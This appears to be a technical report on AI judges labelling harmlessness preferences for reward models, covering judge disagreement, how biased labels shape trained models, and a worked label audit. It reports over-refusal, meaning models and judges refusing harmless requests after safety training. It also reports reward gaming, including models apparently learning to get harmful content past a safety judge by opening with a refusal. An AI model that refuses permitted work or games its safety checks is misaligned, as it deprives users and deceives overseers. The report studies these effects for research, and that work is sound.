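AI judges can differ from people in the same way. The team found 23 MultiPref pairs on which all four people saw the same conflict between criteria. Four reasoning judges still named a winner in 36% to 86% of their valid answers on these pairs, even with the Pareto rule in the prompt. They applied the rule correctly, but to their own scores, which showed no conflict. A policy writer who settles on a rule therefore still has to check how the judge scores each criterion.

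### One list of principles, several sets of labels

Most written policies are lists of principles, and the label can depend on how the judge combines them. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, using three datasets of general preferences between chatbot answers. They had language models propose principles to explain the choices, then vote on each pair under each principle.

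The team turned each list of principles into labels in several ways. A majority rule counts the votes, and a priority rule follows the most accurate principle that applies to the pair. The usual method shows a model the whole list and lets it choose. The model's labels matched the majority rule's on 73.4% of pairs and the priority rule's on 71.0%. Random labels would match on half.

The model also predicted the original choices slightly better than the majority rule did, with 64.5% accuracy against 60.7%. Clifford and colleagues suggest that it filled gaps in vague principles with its own preferences, and that part of its accuracy came from those preferences. In support of this, the difference shrank to 65.5% against 64.6% when they filtered out weak principles and clarified others.

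Overfitting may also explain some of the difference. The team selected the principles that made the majority rule most accurate on the training pairs, and the rule's accuracy fell from 69.5% on those pairs to 60.7% on new ones. A more direct test is to run the judge without any principles, since any accuracy that remains can't come from them. When Alloula and colleagues removed a conventional safety definition from their judges' prompts, accuracy hardly changed.

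Replacing the model can change the votes too. When two models both marked a principle as applicable, they chose the same reply about 73% of the time. But when the team reran a single model, its new votes matched its old ones only about 81% of the time, so most of the disagreement between models could be random.

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) studied preference data about harm, including Anthropic's, in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*. They use "discretion" to mean the freedom an annotator has when principles conflict or don't decide a case. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet used this freedom quite differently from the human annotators. A developer who replaces people with an AI judge may therefore change the priorities reflected in the labels without changing the policy.

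Even a long, detailed policy can leave much open to interpretation. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave three judges OpenAI's full published specification for its models' behaviour and asked them whether responses complied with it. Any two judges agreed about 70% of the time, and they often interpreted the same wording differently. The team had designed the requests to force trade-offs, so agreement would probably be higher on ordinary requests.

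The team also found that very different responses to the same request could all comply with the policy. This is a particular problem for preference labels, because a policy that only separates acceptable from unacceptable replies gives a judge no basis for ranking two acceptable ones.

### Disagreement depends on the criterion and the kind of harm

A policy may be clear enough for one kind of harm and too vague for another. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026), six judges answered yes-or-no questions about individual responses, including whether each was safe. One group of 300 responses concerned automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance, and another 56 concerned violence, crime, self-harm and similar subjects.

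The table gives the results in English for four of the six criteria. The first figure is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The figure in brackets is plain percentage agreement.

| Criterion | Regulated advice and decisions | Violence and similar harms |
|---|---|---|
| Did the response refuse? | 0.40 (99.8%) | 0.90 (95.5%) |
| Was it safe? | −0.04 (73.8%) | 0.60 (92.0%) |
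| Was it helpful? | 0.19 (90.1%) | 0.78 (90.2%) |
| Did it give warnings? | 0.13 (82.2%) | 0.52 (80.6%) |

Percentage agreement can look impressive when almost every answer is the same. The judges agreed 99.8% of the time on whether the advice responses were refusals, but hardly any were, so answering "no" every time would have produced nearly the same figure.

The judges agreed about the safety of the advice no more than chance would predict. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the responses unsafe on the grounds that an AI should not give such advice in regulated fields. GPT-4o-mini, which had written the responses, rated them all safe. Some responses stated a predicted credit score range with no disclaimer. Whether that is unsafe depends on what the developer wants to allow, which a judge can't infer from the word "safe".

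Differences in the responses probably explain part of the difference between the two groups. The responses about violence were mostly refusals or standard disclaimers, which are easy to recognise as safe. The study also has no human labels, so it can't show which judge was right. The judges saw one response at a time, so they might agree more often if asked which of two pieces of advice is safer, but they would probably disagree when one reply gives advice and the other declines.

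Judges may also consider the same things but give them different weight. *Moral Orientation and Calibration* compares 40 judges with human annotators on hate speech, and measures differences in what they consider separately from differences in how they weight it. The two were closely linked among people but less so among judges. A judge whose explanations mention all the right considerations may therefore still weight them differently from the policy writer.

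### What the policy writer can decide in advance

The simplest rule is to prefer the safer reply and consider usefulness only when both are equally safe. This rule favours A in the phishing pair. But it also lets a tiny gain in safety outweigh any loss of usefulness, so a bare refusal would be preferred to an excellent answer that carries almost no risk. Training on such labels would teach a model to refuse too much.

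Ignoring small differences in safety can produce contradictory labels. Suppose usefulness decides whenever two safety scores are within one point, and safety decides otherwise. If three replies score 9, 8 and 7 on safety and 2, 5 and 8 on usefulness, the second beats the first, the third beats the second, and the first beats the third. A reward model that gives each reply a single score can't reproduce all three preferences. A fixed minimum safety score avoids this problem. For example, replies that score at least 7 could always beat those that score lower. Usefulness would decide between two replies that meet the minimum, and safety between two that don't. The labels then depend heavily on the exact minimum. B loses the phishing pair if the minimum is 7 and wins if it is 5.

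Weights allow finer trade-offs, but someone has to choose and defend them. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* tests ranges of weights on HUMAINE, a dataset in which people compared chatbots on four criteria and picked an overall winner. One criterion was trust, ethics and safety. The Pareto rule decided 78.0% of 30,425 comparisons and contradicted people's overall choices in 0.9% of cases. Requiring every weight to be between 0.2 and 0.4 decided another 756 comparisons, all of which had three criteria favouring one chatbot and the fourth favouring the other, but 3.9% of these decisions contradicted people's overall choices.

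The team then tried a more cautious set of weights, which let safety count for up to 0.55. At that weight, safety outweighs the other three criteria combined, so the rule no longer decided the 238 comparisons in which safety was the only criterion favouring one of the responses. People had an overall preference in 225 of these, and in 211 they preferred the less safe response. A developer who chose weights to match people's overall choices would therefore favour the less safe response in nearly all such conflicts. For harmlessness labels, whoever is responsible for the policy should set the weights.

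Worked borderline cases are useful when nobody can specify a safety weight. If specialists decide that A should win the phishing pair, their decision implies a safety weight above 0.57. If they also prefer the more useful reply in a pair where it is 1 point more useful and 2 points less safe, that implies a weight below 0.33. No fixed weight is consistent with both decisions, so the policy writer should look for a distinction missing from the criteria.

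Cases take up specialists' time, and a small number of them may not generalise well. The same team used up to four conflicting comparisons from each of 80 MultiPref annotators to narrow down their weights. The resulting rules contradicted the annotators in 16 of 106 newly decided cases, or 15%. Rewriting the policy can also help. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) revised ambiguous rules to reduce disagreement among a panel of interpreters, and separately added instructions on how to interpret the rules. Each change made judgments more consistent on 5,000 scenarios from real conversations, although consistent judgments can still be wrong.

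The policy writer can also tell the judge to answer "undecided" when the policy doesn't settle which response is better. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* warns that forcing borderline cases into a definite label hides the grey area, which an "undecided" label keeps visible. People must then review the undecided pairs, or the dataset loses them. If the Pareto rule left 22% of pairs undecided, as it did on HUMAINE, a dataset as large as Bai and colleagues' would have about 40,000 undecided pairs. At a dollar or more each, human labels for them would cost at least $40,000.

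An undecided pair is not a tie. Reward models can learn from real ties through an extension of the Bradley-Terry formula, which *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) applies to language models. A common version has a constant k, greater than 1, that makes ties more likely as it grows. With a = exp(r(A)) and b = exp(r(B)),

P(tie) = (k² − 1)ab / [(a + kb)(ka + b)]

*Reward Lightning* (2026), a paper on video generation, sets k to 5. The probability of a tie is then 0.67 when the two scores are equal and 0.33 when they differ by 2.2, so training on a tie pushes the scores together. Training on a soft label of 0.5 does the same.

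Storing a pair as a tie is right for two equally good refusals, but doing so for the phishing pair would teach the reward model that 3 points of safety are worth exactly 4 of usefulness, which corresponds to a safety weight of 0.57. Doing the same for another undecided pair, with gaps of 3 points in safety and 1 in usefulness, would imply a weight of 0.25. The developer would then be training the reward model on contradictory weights for a trade-off that the policy leaves open.

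It is better to leave undecided pairs out or have people label them. If the developer leaves them out, the finished reward model will still rank A and B, because it gives each reply a single score using whatever it has learned from other pairs. Having specialists label even a sample of the undecided pairs would give the developer some control over that ranking.

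## How biased labels change the reward model and the model trained on it

Training fits a reward model to all of its labels, including the mistaken ones. Random errors mostly make its scores less spread out. Biased labels make it give higher scores to text with some property, such as an opening apology, and the model trained against those scores can then raise its score on every prompt by adding that property.

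### Random flips shrink the reward gap

Suppose a perfect judge would prefer the refusal in the wifi pair with probability q, but each label has a chance ε of flipping to the other reply. The refusal then wins with probability

q′ = (1 − ε)q + ε(1 − q)

If q is 0.90 and ε is 0.10, q′ is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) proves that, under the Bradley-Terry formula, the loss is lowest when the reward model reproduces the probabilities behind its training comparisons. The gap between the two scores therefore falls from 2.20 to 1.52. The refusal still wins, and rearranging the formula shows why:

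q′ − 0.5 = (1 − 2ε)(q − 0.5)

If fewer than half of the labels flip, q′ is on the same side of 0.5 as q, so the order of the two replies doesn't change.

Flips shrink large gaps more than small ones:

| Preference without errors | Preference with 10% flips | Gap without errors | Gap with 10% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| 0.90 | 0.82 | 2.20 | 1.52 |
| 0.99 | 0.89 | 4.60 | 2.11 |

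When 10% of labels are flipped, q′ can't exceed 0.90, so no gap can exceed 2.20. This limit matters when the developer combines harmlessness and helpfulness scores. If a harmful answer scores 3 points higher on helpfulness, a harmlessness gap of 4.60 outweighs that, but a gap of 2.11 does not. Random label errors can therefore make the trained model less safe even if they never change which answer the reward model scores as more harmless.

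Reward models tolerate a good deal of random error. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) flipped labels in four datasets and found reward models fairly robust, although their predicted preferences moved towards 0.5, as the formula implies. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model built on Llama-3.1-8B still scored 0.804 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, with 25% of its labels corrupted at random. With entirely random labels it scored 0.532, about chance. The model trained against the rewards may tolerate less error. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) found that its performance can be highly sensitive to an increase in noise.

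Real labelling errors are also spread unevenly. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 38.97% of the labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's human-labelled dataset, are noisy, and argues that ambiguous prompts attract more disagreement. At that rate, a preference of 0.90 becomes 0.59 and the reward gap falls from 2.20 to 0.36. If the flips were concentrated on a few ambiguous subjects, the reward model would learn to penalise harm less on those subjects, even though each flip was random.

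### A bonus in the labels becomes a bonus in the reward

Now suppose the judge makes no random errors but adds w to the log-odds of any reply that opens with an apology. Let d be the log-odds that reply A would get on content alone. A reward model that fits these labels has

r(A) − r(B) = d + w × (apology in A − apology in B)

where "apology" is 1 if the reply opens with one and 0 otherwise. The scores that satisfy this for every pair are the correct scores plus w for each apology.

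*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) likewise argues that when human raters' condition affects their judgment, a reward model will learn the errors that consistently favour one direction. The paper does not train a reward model to test this. In its example, bias moves a preference from 0.50 to 0.53, which adds only 0.12 to the reward gap.

Optimisation can turn a small bonus into a large change in behaviour. If β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting point, the model that best balances reward against penalty gives each reply a probability proportional to

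starting probability × exp(reward / β)

An apology that adds w to a reply's reward therefore multiplies the odds of apologising by exp(w / β), if the replies are otherwise equally good. If w is 0.62, the score lead that corresponds to a 65% win rate, and β is 0.1, the odds rise almost 500-fold. A model that used to apologise in 5% of its replies would then do so in about 96%. Even a w of 0.12 would triple the odds and raise the rate to about 15%. These rates are for the optimum, which training moves towards but usually stops before reaching.

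A reward bonus for opening with an apology mainly makes the trained model apologise too much, perhaps even when someone asks how to reset their own router password, unless the training data include harmless requests that train the reward model not to favour needless apologies. The bonus doesn't necessarily make the model more harmful, because a harmless reply can open with an apology too, and it then outscores an apologetic harmful reply by as much as it would if neither got the bonus.

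The danger is greater when an apology makes the judge less sensitive to the harm that follows it. Suppose the judge scores a harmless reply 2.15 higher than a plainly harmful one, but only 0.30 higher when both open with an apology. A harmful reply that opens with an apology can then win if it is slightly more helpful.

### What follows for each bias

For most judge biases, the effect on training is an inference from tests of the judge.

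Position bias does the least damage when the order of the responses is random. In the earlier example, a moderately biased judge's labels averaged 0.60 when content alone would have given 0.62, so the reward gap fell from 0.49 to 0.41. With a bias as strong as Claude Haiku 4.5's, a gap of 2 would shrink to about 0.12, and the reward model would learn very little about harm.

A fixed order is worse because the bias can favour one source, such as a newer model whose replies always come first. Lee and colleagues found that when PaLM 2 Large chose the same position in both orders, it chose the first 94% of the time, so nearly all of those verdicts would have gone to the newer model. The same problem arises when a judge compares replies during reinforcement learning, so *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) randomises the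 order whenever it collects rewards. One model in its comparison scored 29.6 on one test with the replies in one order and 75.8 with the order reversed.

A reward model can pick up a judge's self-preference by learning to recognise the phrasing the judge favours. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) argues that self-preference matters little when both replies come from the same model, but a judge's preference for familiar phrasing can still affect such pairs. There is some evidence from training that self-preference carries over, since models that learned only from a judge's choices showed 5.2% preference leakage.

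A reward model can learn the safety boundary that its judge has learned. In the example of the mental-health charity, the judge only slightly favoured refusing, and the reward model learned to score the refusal 0.41 higher than the useful reply. If the model being trained started out refusing 20% of such requests and β was again 0.1, the optimum would be to refuse about 94% of them.

### Experiments that add a bias to the labels

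Few published experiments compare models trained on labels with and without a particular judge bias, and the closest ones don't concern harmlessness. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) studied formatting in *From Lists to Emojis*. They removed the pairs that contained bold text or lists from UltraFeedback, a preference dataset labelled by GPT-4, which left 71,600 pairs. They then added a few pairs in which the two responses differed only in formatting, and labelled the formatted one as better.

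For each mixture, they trained a reward model from Llama-3-8B and tested it on 200 new pairs that also differed only in formatting. An unbiased reward model should prefer the formatted version about half the time.

| Biased pairs added | Prefers bold text | Prefers lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

Each column comes from adding only that kind of pair. About 500 pairs, or 0.70% of the dataset, were enough to create a strong preference for bold text. The effect was probably so large because the two responses in each added pair differed only in bold text, whereas a judge's bias would usually be spread over pairs that also differ in content. The responses in each test pair also differ only in bold text, so a small bonus can decide the comparison. The 88% therefore measures how consistently the reward model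 favours bold text, not by how much.

The team then trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on pairs that the reward models had ranked. The model already used a lot of bold text and lists, and it used more after training with any of the reward models, including the one with no added bias. So removing formatted pairs from the data didn't prevent the increase. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) also found that filtering out the biased pairs only partly removed the bias and considerably lowered the reward model's score on RewardBench.

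Nobody appears to have published the equivalent test for apologies in harmlessness data. A developer could easily run it by adding pairs of equally harmful replies, labelling the apologetic reply in each pair as safer, and training one reward model with these pairs and one without.

### Unwanted traits that come with better replies

Labels can also reward an unwanted trait when the judge has no preference for it, as long as the trait tends to appear in the better responses. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) created this situation in *Alignment Tampering* by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B to answer prompts containing "can you" with either a good response that mentioned "AI" or a poor one that didn't.

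GPT-4.1 ranked four of the model's responses to each of 5,120 prompts for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst became a preference pair. Only the preferred response contained "AI" in 41.21% of the pairs, compared with 0.12% where only the rejected response did. GPT-4.1 was not biased towards the word, since it chose the response without it 79.4% of the time when two responses were otherwise similar. Human annotators given the same task produced a similar imbalance, 36.05% against 1.31%.

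The reward model still learned to give higher scores to responses containing the word "AI". On 1,000 pairs of similar responses, it scored the one with "AI" higher 76.9% of the time, by an average of 0.61 points. Reinforcement learning and DPO both raised the share of responses that mentioned "AI" from 19.4% to about 100%. Picking the highest-scoring of 16 responses, with no further training, raised it from 20% to 60%.

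The labels did not cause all of this. The team also tested four outside reward models that scored responses without the word higher when the content was similar. Using these models to choose the best of several responses still made "AI" more common, because the responses that mentioned it were better. When the team weakened the link between the word and quality, the word's share rose less, from 11.0% to 33.2%. When they almost removed the link, the share did not rise.

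The team also trained reward models on the biased pairs and used them to train two ordinary models that did not associate the word "AI" with quality. With Qwen3-4B, the share of responses mentioning "AI" roughly doubled, from 10.0% to 21.4%. With Llama-3.2-3B, it rose by only 4 points, from 11.0% to 15.0%. These increases are a better guide than the 100% figure to the effect of biased labels alone, though they may be slightly too high, because the control was a selection test with an outside reward model rather than a second round of reinforcement learning with unbiased labels.

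When the team mixed biased pairs into HH-RLHF, a small share was again enough to bias the model. Once they made up 5% of the data, the word "AI" became more common in responses, by about as much as with the full biased dataset. Two specialised reward models that resist such shortcuts kept the share of responses with "AI" to at most 59% and 67%, but they also limited the improvement in quality.

Hahm and colleagues trained the unwanted trait into their model, and they leave open whether the problem arises naturally. It is likely to arise in harmlessness data, because safe replies open with an apology so often that even a judge with no preference for apologies would end up rewarding them.

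### Preferences with no visible trace in the text

A judge's preference may pass to another model even through text unrelated to that preference. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B write number sequences and used a second copy of the model to judge them in pairs. They told the judge that it loved a certain animal, and in each pair they marked as preferred the sequence whose probability this instruction raised more. They then trained one model on these labels and another on the same pairs with the labels swapped.

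After DPO, the model with the original labels gave the target animal a higher probability than its counterpart on 96% of questions for lions, 82% for cats and 52% for pandas. The effect largely disappeared when the judge was given two sequences and output its choice, as an ordinary AI judge does. With the same instructed judge, the figures fell to 12%, 0% and 34%, the opposite of the intended direction. A judge that the team had fine-tuned to favour the animal did better for lions and pandas but not for cats.

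*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) looked for the same effect in reinforcement learning, with models of one to two billion parameters. The reward was the probability that the judge assigned to the invented words or numbers the model wrote. The study paired each run with another whose judge preferred a different animal. In 17 of 48 experiments, the model's preference moved detectably towards its judge's animal, but a typical shift changed the relative probability of the two animals' names by only about 7%.

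In two experiments, the team removed only the part of the reward that differed between the two judges. The transfer disappeared in both, which is good evidence that the judge's preference caused it. The team detected no transfer in any single experiment where the judge came from a different model family. In a further 12 experiments, the judges favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers. By the end of training, six of these showed a clear effect, with the model moving toward the judge's preference in four and away from it in two.

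These results concern rewards computed from a judge's internal probabilities for a text. They give little reason to think that an ordinary choice between two refusals carries a strong hidden signal, but they are another reason to use an unrelated judge.

### Harsh and boilerplate replies in Constitutional AI

The original Constitutional AI models are an early example of the effects of training for too long on rewards learned from AI labels. Some became overly harsh in response to harmful prompts. Others added stock phrases to most of their replies, such as assurances that the user was valued and cared for. One model correctly rejected a claim of racial superiority, then reassured the user and offered to listen.

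This fits the fixed-bonus account, because a reassuring sentence is easy to add to any reply. But the Anthropic team did not trace the phrases to the labels. The judge may have favoured them, or the reward model may have overvalued a tone that was common in the preferred replies. The team rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory and overreactive replies and, after reading samples, thought this helped.

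Human labels had caused a similar problem. A model trained on them had harmlessness ratings that declined late in training. The team suspected that the model had become more and more evasive, which counted against it under the raters' new instructions.

### Safety judges used directly as rewards

A developer can leave out the reward model and use a judge's verdicts as the reward during training. The judge's errors then affect the trained model directly, which makes their effect easier to study. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) did this in *Jev-as-a-Reward* with Jev, a commercial judge that returns the probability that a response is harmful.

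They first looked for errors on responses that people had labelled. Jev confidently labelled 30 of 267 harmful responses safe, but never confidently labelled a safe response harmful. Two open guard models also missed 15 and 16 of those 30, respectively. The first guard would have missed only about three of them if its errors were independent of Jev's, so the judges tend to miss the same harmful responses.

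The team then trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B for 300 steps. At each step, the model wrote eight responses to each of 32 prompts, and training favoured those with higher rewards than the others for the same prompt. For harmful prompts, the main version of the reward was 1 minus Jev's estimated probability of harm. For other prompts, the reward fell as Jev's estimated probability of a refusal rose.

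With the probability reward, the model came to produce less of the harm that Jev misses. According to a separate judge, Qwen3Guard, the share of responses to harmful prompts that were harmful but confidently passed by Jev fell in all 11 runs, significantly in seven of them. In the main Llama run, it fell from 1.48% to 0.54%. Harm that Jev could detect usually fell faster, so the harm it missed made up a growing share of what remained.

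The result was worse when the team turned the same probabilities into a yes/no reward, with 1 for a harm probability below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Confidently passed harm rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in the two Llama runs. A yes/no reward stays the same when the probability of harm falls from 0.4 to 0.1. It also gave all eight responses the same reward for 92% of harmful prompts, compared with 70% to 75% for the probability reward, and the model can't learn from a prompt when all its responses get the same reward.

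Standard tests would not have revealed this difference. The table shows the Llama results, with one figure for each of two runs. HarmBench measures how often a model complies with harmful requests, and OR-Bench-Hard measures how often it refuses harmless requests that look risky. AlpacaEval uses the kind of instructions people write and measures how often another AI judge prefers the model's answer to the original model's.

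| Reward | Complies with harmful requests | Refuses harmless requests | Beats the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.7% | 28.7% | 50% by definition |
| Jev's probability | 4.0%, 15.3% | 25.6%, 15.7% | 22.7%, 34.1% |
| Jev's yes/no verdict | 16.3%, 16.7% | 9.0%, 24.0% | 27.5%, 33.9% |
| Jev's probability, with GPT-4o-mini judging uncertain cases | 2.3%, 9.7% | 49.7%, 39.3% | 17.0%, 26.2% |
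| Jev's probability, plus helpfulness on other prompts | 1.7%, 3.3% | 42.8%, 22.9% | 59.4%, 53.2% |

The yes/no reward made the model look safer on HarmBench, but harmful responses were confidently passed as safe more often. The table also shows how much helpfulness a model can lose when the reward doesn't measure it.

The team also trained Llama with WildGuard as the judge, which is a relevant test for apologies because WildGuard's training data label every refusal as harmless. With gpt-oss-120b as a second measuring judge, the rate of harmful responses confidently passed as harmless rose in both runs, significantly in one (from 0.95% to 2.01%). Most of the responses behind the increase opened with a refusal and then gave the requested content, as one would expect if Llama had learned to get harmful content past WildGuard by refusing first. But there was no such increase when Qwen3Guard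 was the measuring judge, and no person checked these responses, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

The size of Jev's blind spot is also uncertain. Two human annotators labelled 200 responses from late in training. Only 13.3% of the responses that Jev confidently passed and Qwen3Guard flagged were harmful according to the final human labels, so the judges used to measure the problem had greatly overstated it. The annotators marked ten confidently passed responses as harmful in total. GPT-4o-mini caught none of these, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught only one. However, the annotators often disagreed and never both called any of these ten harmful, so some of the blind spot may reflect an unclear definition of harm.

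### Refusing too much as a result of training

The runs that sent uncertain cases to GPT-4o-mini come close to testing how an overcautious judge affects the trained model. In a sample of responses that Jev was unsure about, GPT-4o-mini labelled 58.1% of the harmless ones as harmful. Llama trained with its verdicts refused 49.7% and 39.3% of the harmless OR-Bench-Hard requests, compared with 25.6% and 15.7% when Jev alone supplied the reward. The higher refusal rates are consistent with the judge's caution passing to the model, but the reward for uncertain cases also changed from a probability to a yes/no verdict, and the two Qwen runs gave conflicting results.

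A model can refuse too much even when every label is correct. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) fine-tuned models on toxic prompts from HH-RLHF paired with safe refusals written by GPT-4o. The models became much safer, but they also rejected over 20% of prompts that merely seemed toxic, and the problem appeared early in training. According to the paper, learning to refuse one prompt also makes a model more likely to refuse prompts that it represents in a similar way. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) supports this, finding that models more often reject harmless requests that are close in meaning to the cues they have learned to refuse. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) also treats refusals of harmless requests as a problem that can arise with correct safety labels. Excessive refusal alone therefore doesn't show that the judge was biased.

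The wording of refusals in training data also affects how often a model refuses harmless requests. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 256 safety examples and 1,024 general ones. In one version, the safe replies opened with a stock refusal and then gave a reason. In another, the replies gave only the reason. The model trained with stock refusals complied with 39% of the XSTest requests that sound dangerous but are harmless, while the one trained on reasons alone complied with 71%. On the team's two tests of harmful requests, the model trained with stock refusals complied with 2% on each, and the one trained on reasons alone complied with 2% and 6%. When the reasons named the specific danger in the request, compliance with harmless requests reached 80%.

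Those models learned by imitating replies, not from rewards, so the study doesn't show what a judge's preference for refusal wording would do. It does suggest that such a preference could do more harm than adding unnecessary apologies. If a reward model scores stock refusals higher, reinforcement learning would produce more of them, and in these experiments such text made it harder for a model to tell dangerous requests from harmless ones.

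Preference data can also teach a model when not to refuse. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a reward model whose training data included safe prompts, each paired with a safe answer and a deliberately generated, unnecessary refusal that was marked as rejected. A reward model that scored refusals higher regardless of the prompt would rank every one of these pairs wrongly, so training on them reduces that bias.

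## Checking and correcting a set of AI labels before training

Even a small share of biased labels can bias a reward model, so a developer should look for them before training, while they are still easy to replace.

The numbers in this example audit are invented unless a study is named. One AI judge has labelled 50,000 preference pairs about hacking, violence, hate speech and self-harm, judging each pair once in random order. The developer samples 400 pairs and runs six checks.

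### Human labels for a balanced sample

The developer sorts the pairs into 16 groups by combining the four harm areas with four kinds of pair: a refusal and a harmful answer; two harmful answers; two refusals; and a refusal and a safe answer to a harmless request. The developer then draws 25 pairs from each group to get the 400.

A purely random sample would contain too few pairs from the rarer groups. In *Safer or Luckier?*, only 108 of the 2,303 pairs concerned self-harm, so a random sample of 400 would include about 19 of them. If a judge agreed with people on 59% of these, the 95% interval would run from about 37% to 81%, which is too wide to tell a good judge from random guessing. With 100 self-harm pairs, it would run from 49% to 69%.

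Two people label each pair using the same written safety policy as the judge, without seeing the judge's label, and a third person settles disagreements. This costs around $900 at a dollar a label, and more if specialists do the labelling.

| Harm area | Share of the dataset | Two people agree | Judge agrees with the final human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 35% | 80% | 82% |
| Violence | 35% | 82% | 84% |
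| Hate speech | 25% | 76% | 78% |
| Self-harm | 5% | 78% | 56% |

The judge agrees with humans 80% of the time when each area is weighted by its share of the dataset. Leaving out self-harm would raise this only to 82%, so it is hard to tell from the overall figure that the judge is close to guessing in that area.

A real judge's overall agreement with people can also hide a weak area. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Llama 3 70B agreed with people on 71% of all pairs but on only 59% of those about self-harm. Half of all the pairs concerned child sexual abuse material, and it agreed with people on 78% of those. If it had been wrong about every self-harm pair, its overall agreement would still have been about 68%. The best judge overall may also be a poor choice for a particular area. Mistral Large agreed with people on 68% of all pairs, but on 73% of those about sexually explicit content, compared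 with Llama's 59%.

If people agree with one another in an area but the judge doesn't agree with them, as with self-harm in the table, the judge has failed there, and the developer should relabel that area using another judge or people. If people also agree with one another on only 58% of the pairs, the written safety policy is probably unclear, and the developer should clarify it before paying for new labels.

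### The swap test

Next, the developer shows the judge the same 400 pairs in the opposite order. It picks a different reply in 72 of them, a rate of 18%. The 95% interval is

0.18 ± 1.96 × √(0.18 × 0.82 / 400) = 0.18 ± 0.038

or about 14% to 22%.

This rate applies to a sample with equal numbers of each kind of pair, but the dataset has a different mix. Suppose the inconsistent verdicts break down as follows.

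| Kind of pair | Inconsistent, out of 100 | Share of the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| A refusal and a harmful answer | 4 | 10% |
| Two harmful answers | 20 | 4% |
| Two refusals | 36 | 80% |
| A refusal and a safe answer | 12 | 6% |

Weighting each rate by its share of the dataset gives an overall rate of 31%, with an interval of about 23% to 38%. The sample of 400 would have given a much lower estimate.

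Some verdicts change even when the order stays the same. *Safer or Luckier?* repeated its runs at temperature zero and found that GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its verdicts and Mistral 8x7B changed none. The paper attributes the changes partly to small numerical differences in how servers process batches of requests, which can change a verdict when the judge has almost no preference. The developer should therefore rerun the original order as well. If 4% of verdicts change on the rerun, randomness explains only a small part of the 18%.

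The inconsistent verdicts can also show whether the judge has a position bias. If it chose the reply shown second both times in 58 of the 72 cases and the reply shown first in the other 14, it has a position bias, because random changes would split the cases 36 to 36, give or take 8. The remedy is to ask the judge about all 50,000 pairs in the other order, which costs less than $500, and combine the log-odds from both orders.

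The calculation is slightly different when the judge can declare ties. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) adds up the probability of each outcome over both orders and picks the outcome with the largest total. Suppose the judge gives A, B and a tie probabilities of 0.50, 0.20 and 0.30 in one order, and 0.30, 0.25 and 0.45 in the other. Its verdict is A in the first order and a tie in the second, and a common rule would record the pair as a tie. The totals are 0.80 for A, 0.45 for B and 0.75 for a tie, so *TrustJudge* picks A.

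Wang and colleagues also check whether a judge contradicts itself across several replies to one prompt. It might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, or call A and B tied and B and C tied but prefer A to C. With Llama-3.1-70B as judge, adding the probabilities reduced the rate of such contradictions from 15.2% to 4.4%. Most of the contradictions involved ties, and the method used for comparison recorded every inconsistent pair as a tie, so some of the improvement comes from replacing that crude rule. The pattern with two ties can also be reasonable if the differences between A and B and between B and C are too small to notice. Circular preferences are a more serious fault, because they can't be reproduced by giving each reply a single score.

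### Altered copies

The developer now takes 50 harmful replies from the sample and has the judge compare each with a copy that opens with an apology. The judge picks the copy as safer 31 times and the original 3 times, and correctly calls the other 16 pairs ties.

To see how often the judge's bias towards apologies produces wrong labels, the developer pairs harmless replies that don't apologise with harmful ones that do. If the judge picks the harmless reply in 49 of 50 pairs, the apology mostly affects comparisons between similar replies. If it picks the harmless reply in only 35, many ordinary labels also depend on whether a reply apologises.

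The developer can relabel the pairs using a narrower question about what the reply explains, then repeat the test. If no available judge passes, people should label the affected pairs, or the developer should discard them. The same test works for other changes that don't affect how harmful a reply is, such as adding bold text or a closing offer of help.

### A changed policy

Agreement on self-harm could be low because the judge ignores the written safety policy. To test this, the developer selects 40 self-harm pairs where reversing the policy would reverse the correct choice, and runs the judge on them under both policies. Only 7 verdicts change, compared with 31 on a set of 40 pairs about resetting passwords, where one policy permits the topic and the other forbids it.

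The judge can evidently follow an unfamiliar policy, so its learned safety boundary on self-harm is the likely cause. The developer can relabel these pairs by asking the judge only factual questions about each reply and applying the policy in code. If that fails too, specialists would have to label about 2,500 pairs, or 5% of the dataset. If a judge's verdicts also change when the developer merely rewords the policy, that is a different problem, and averaging its labels over several wordings may help.

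### Comparing source models

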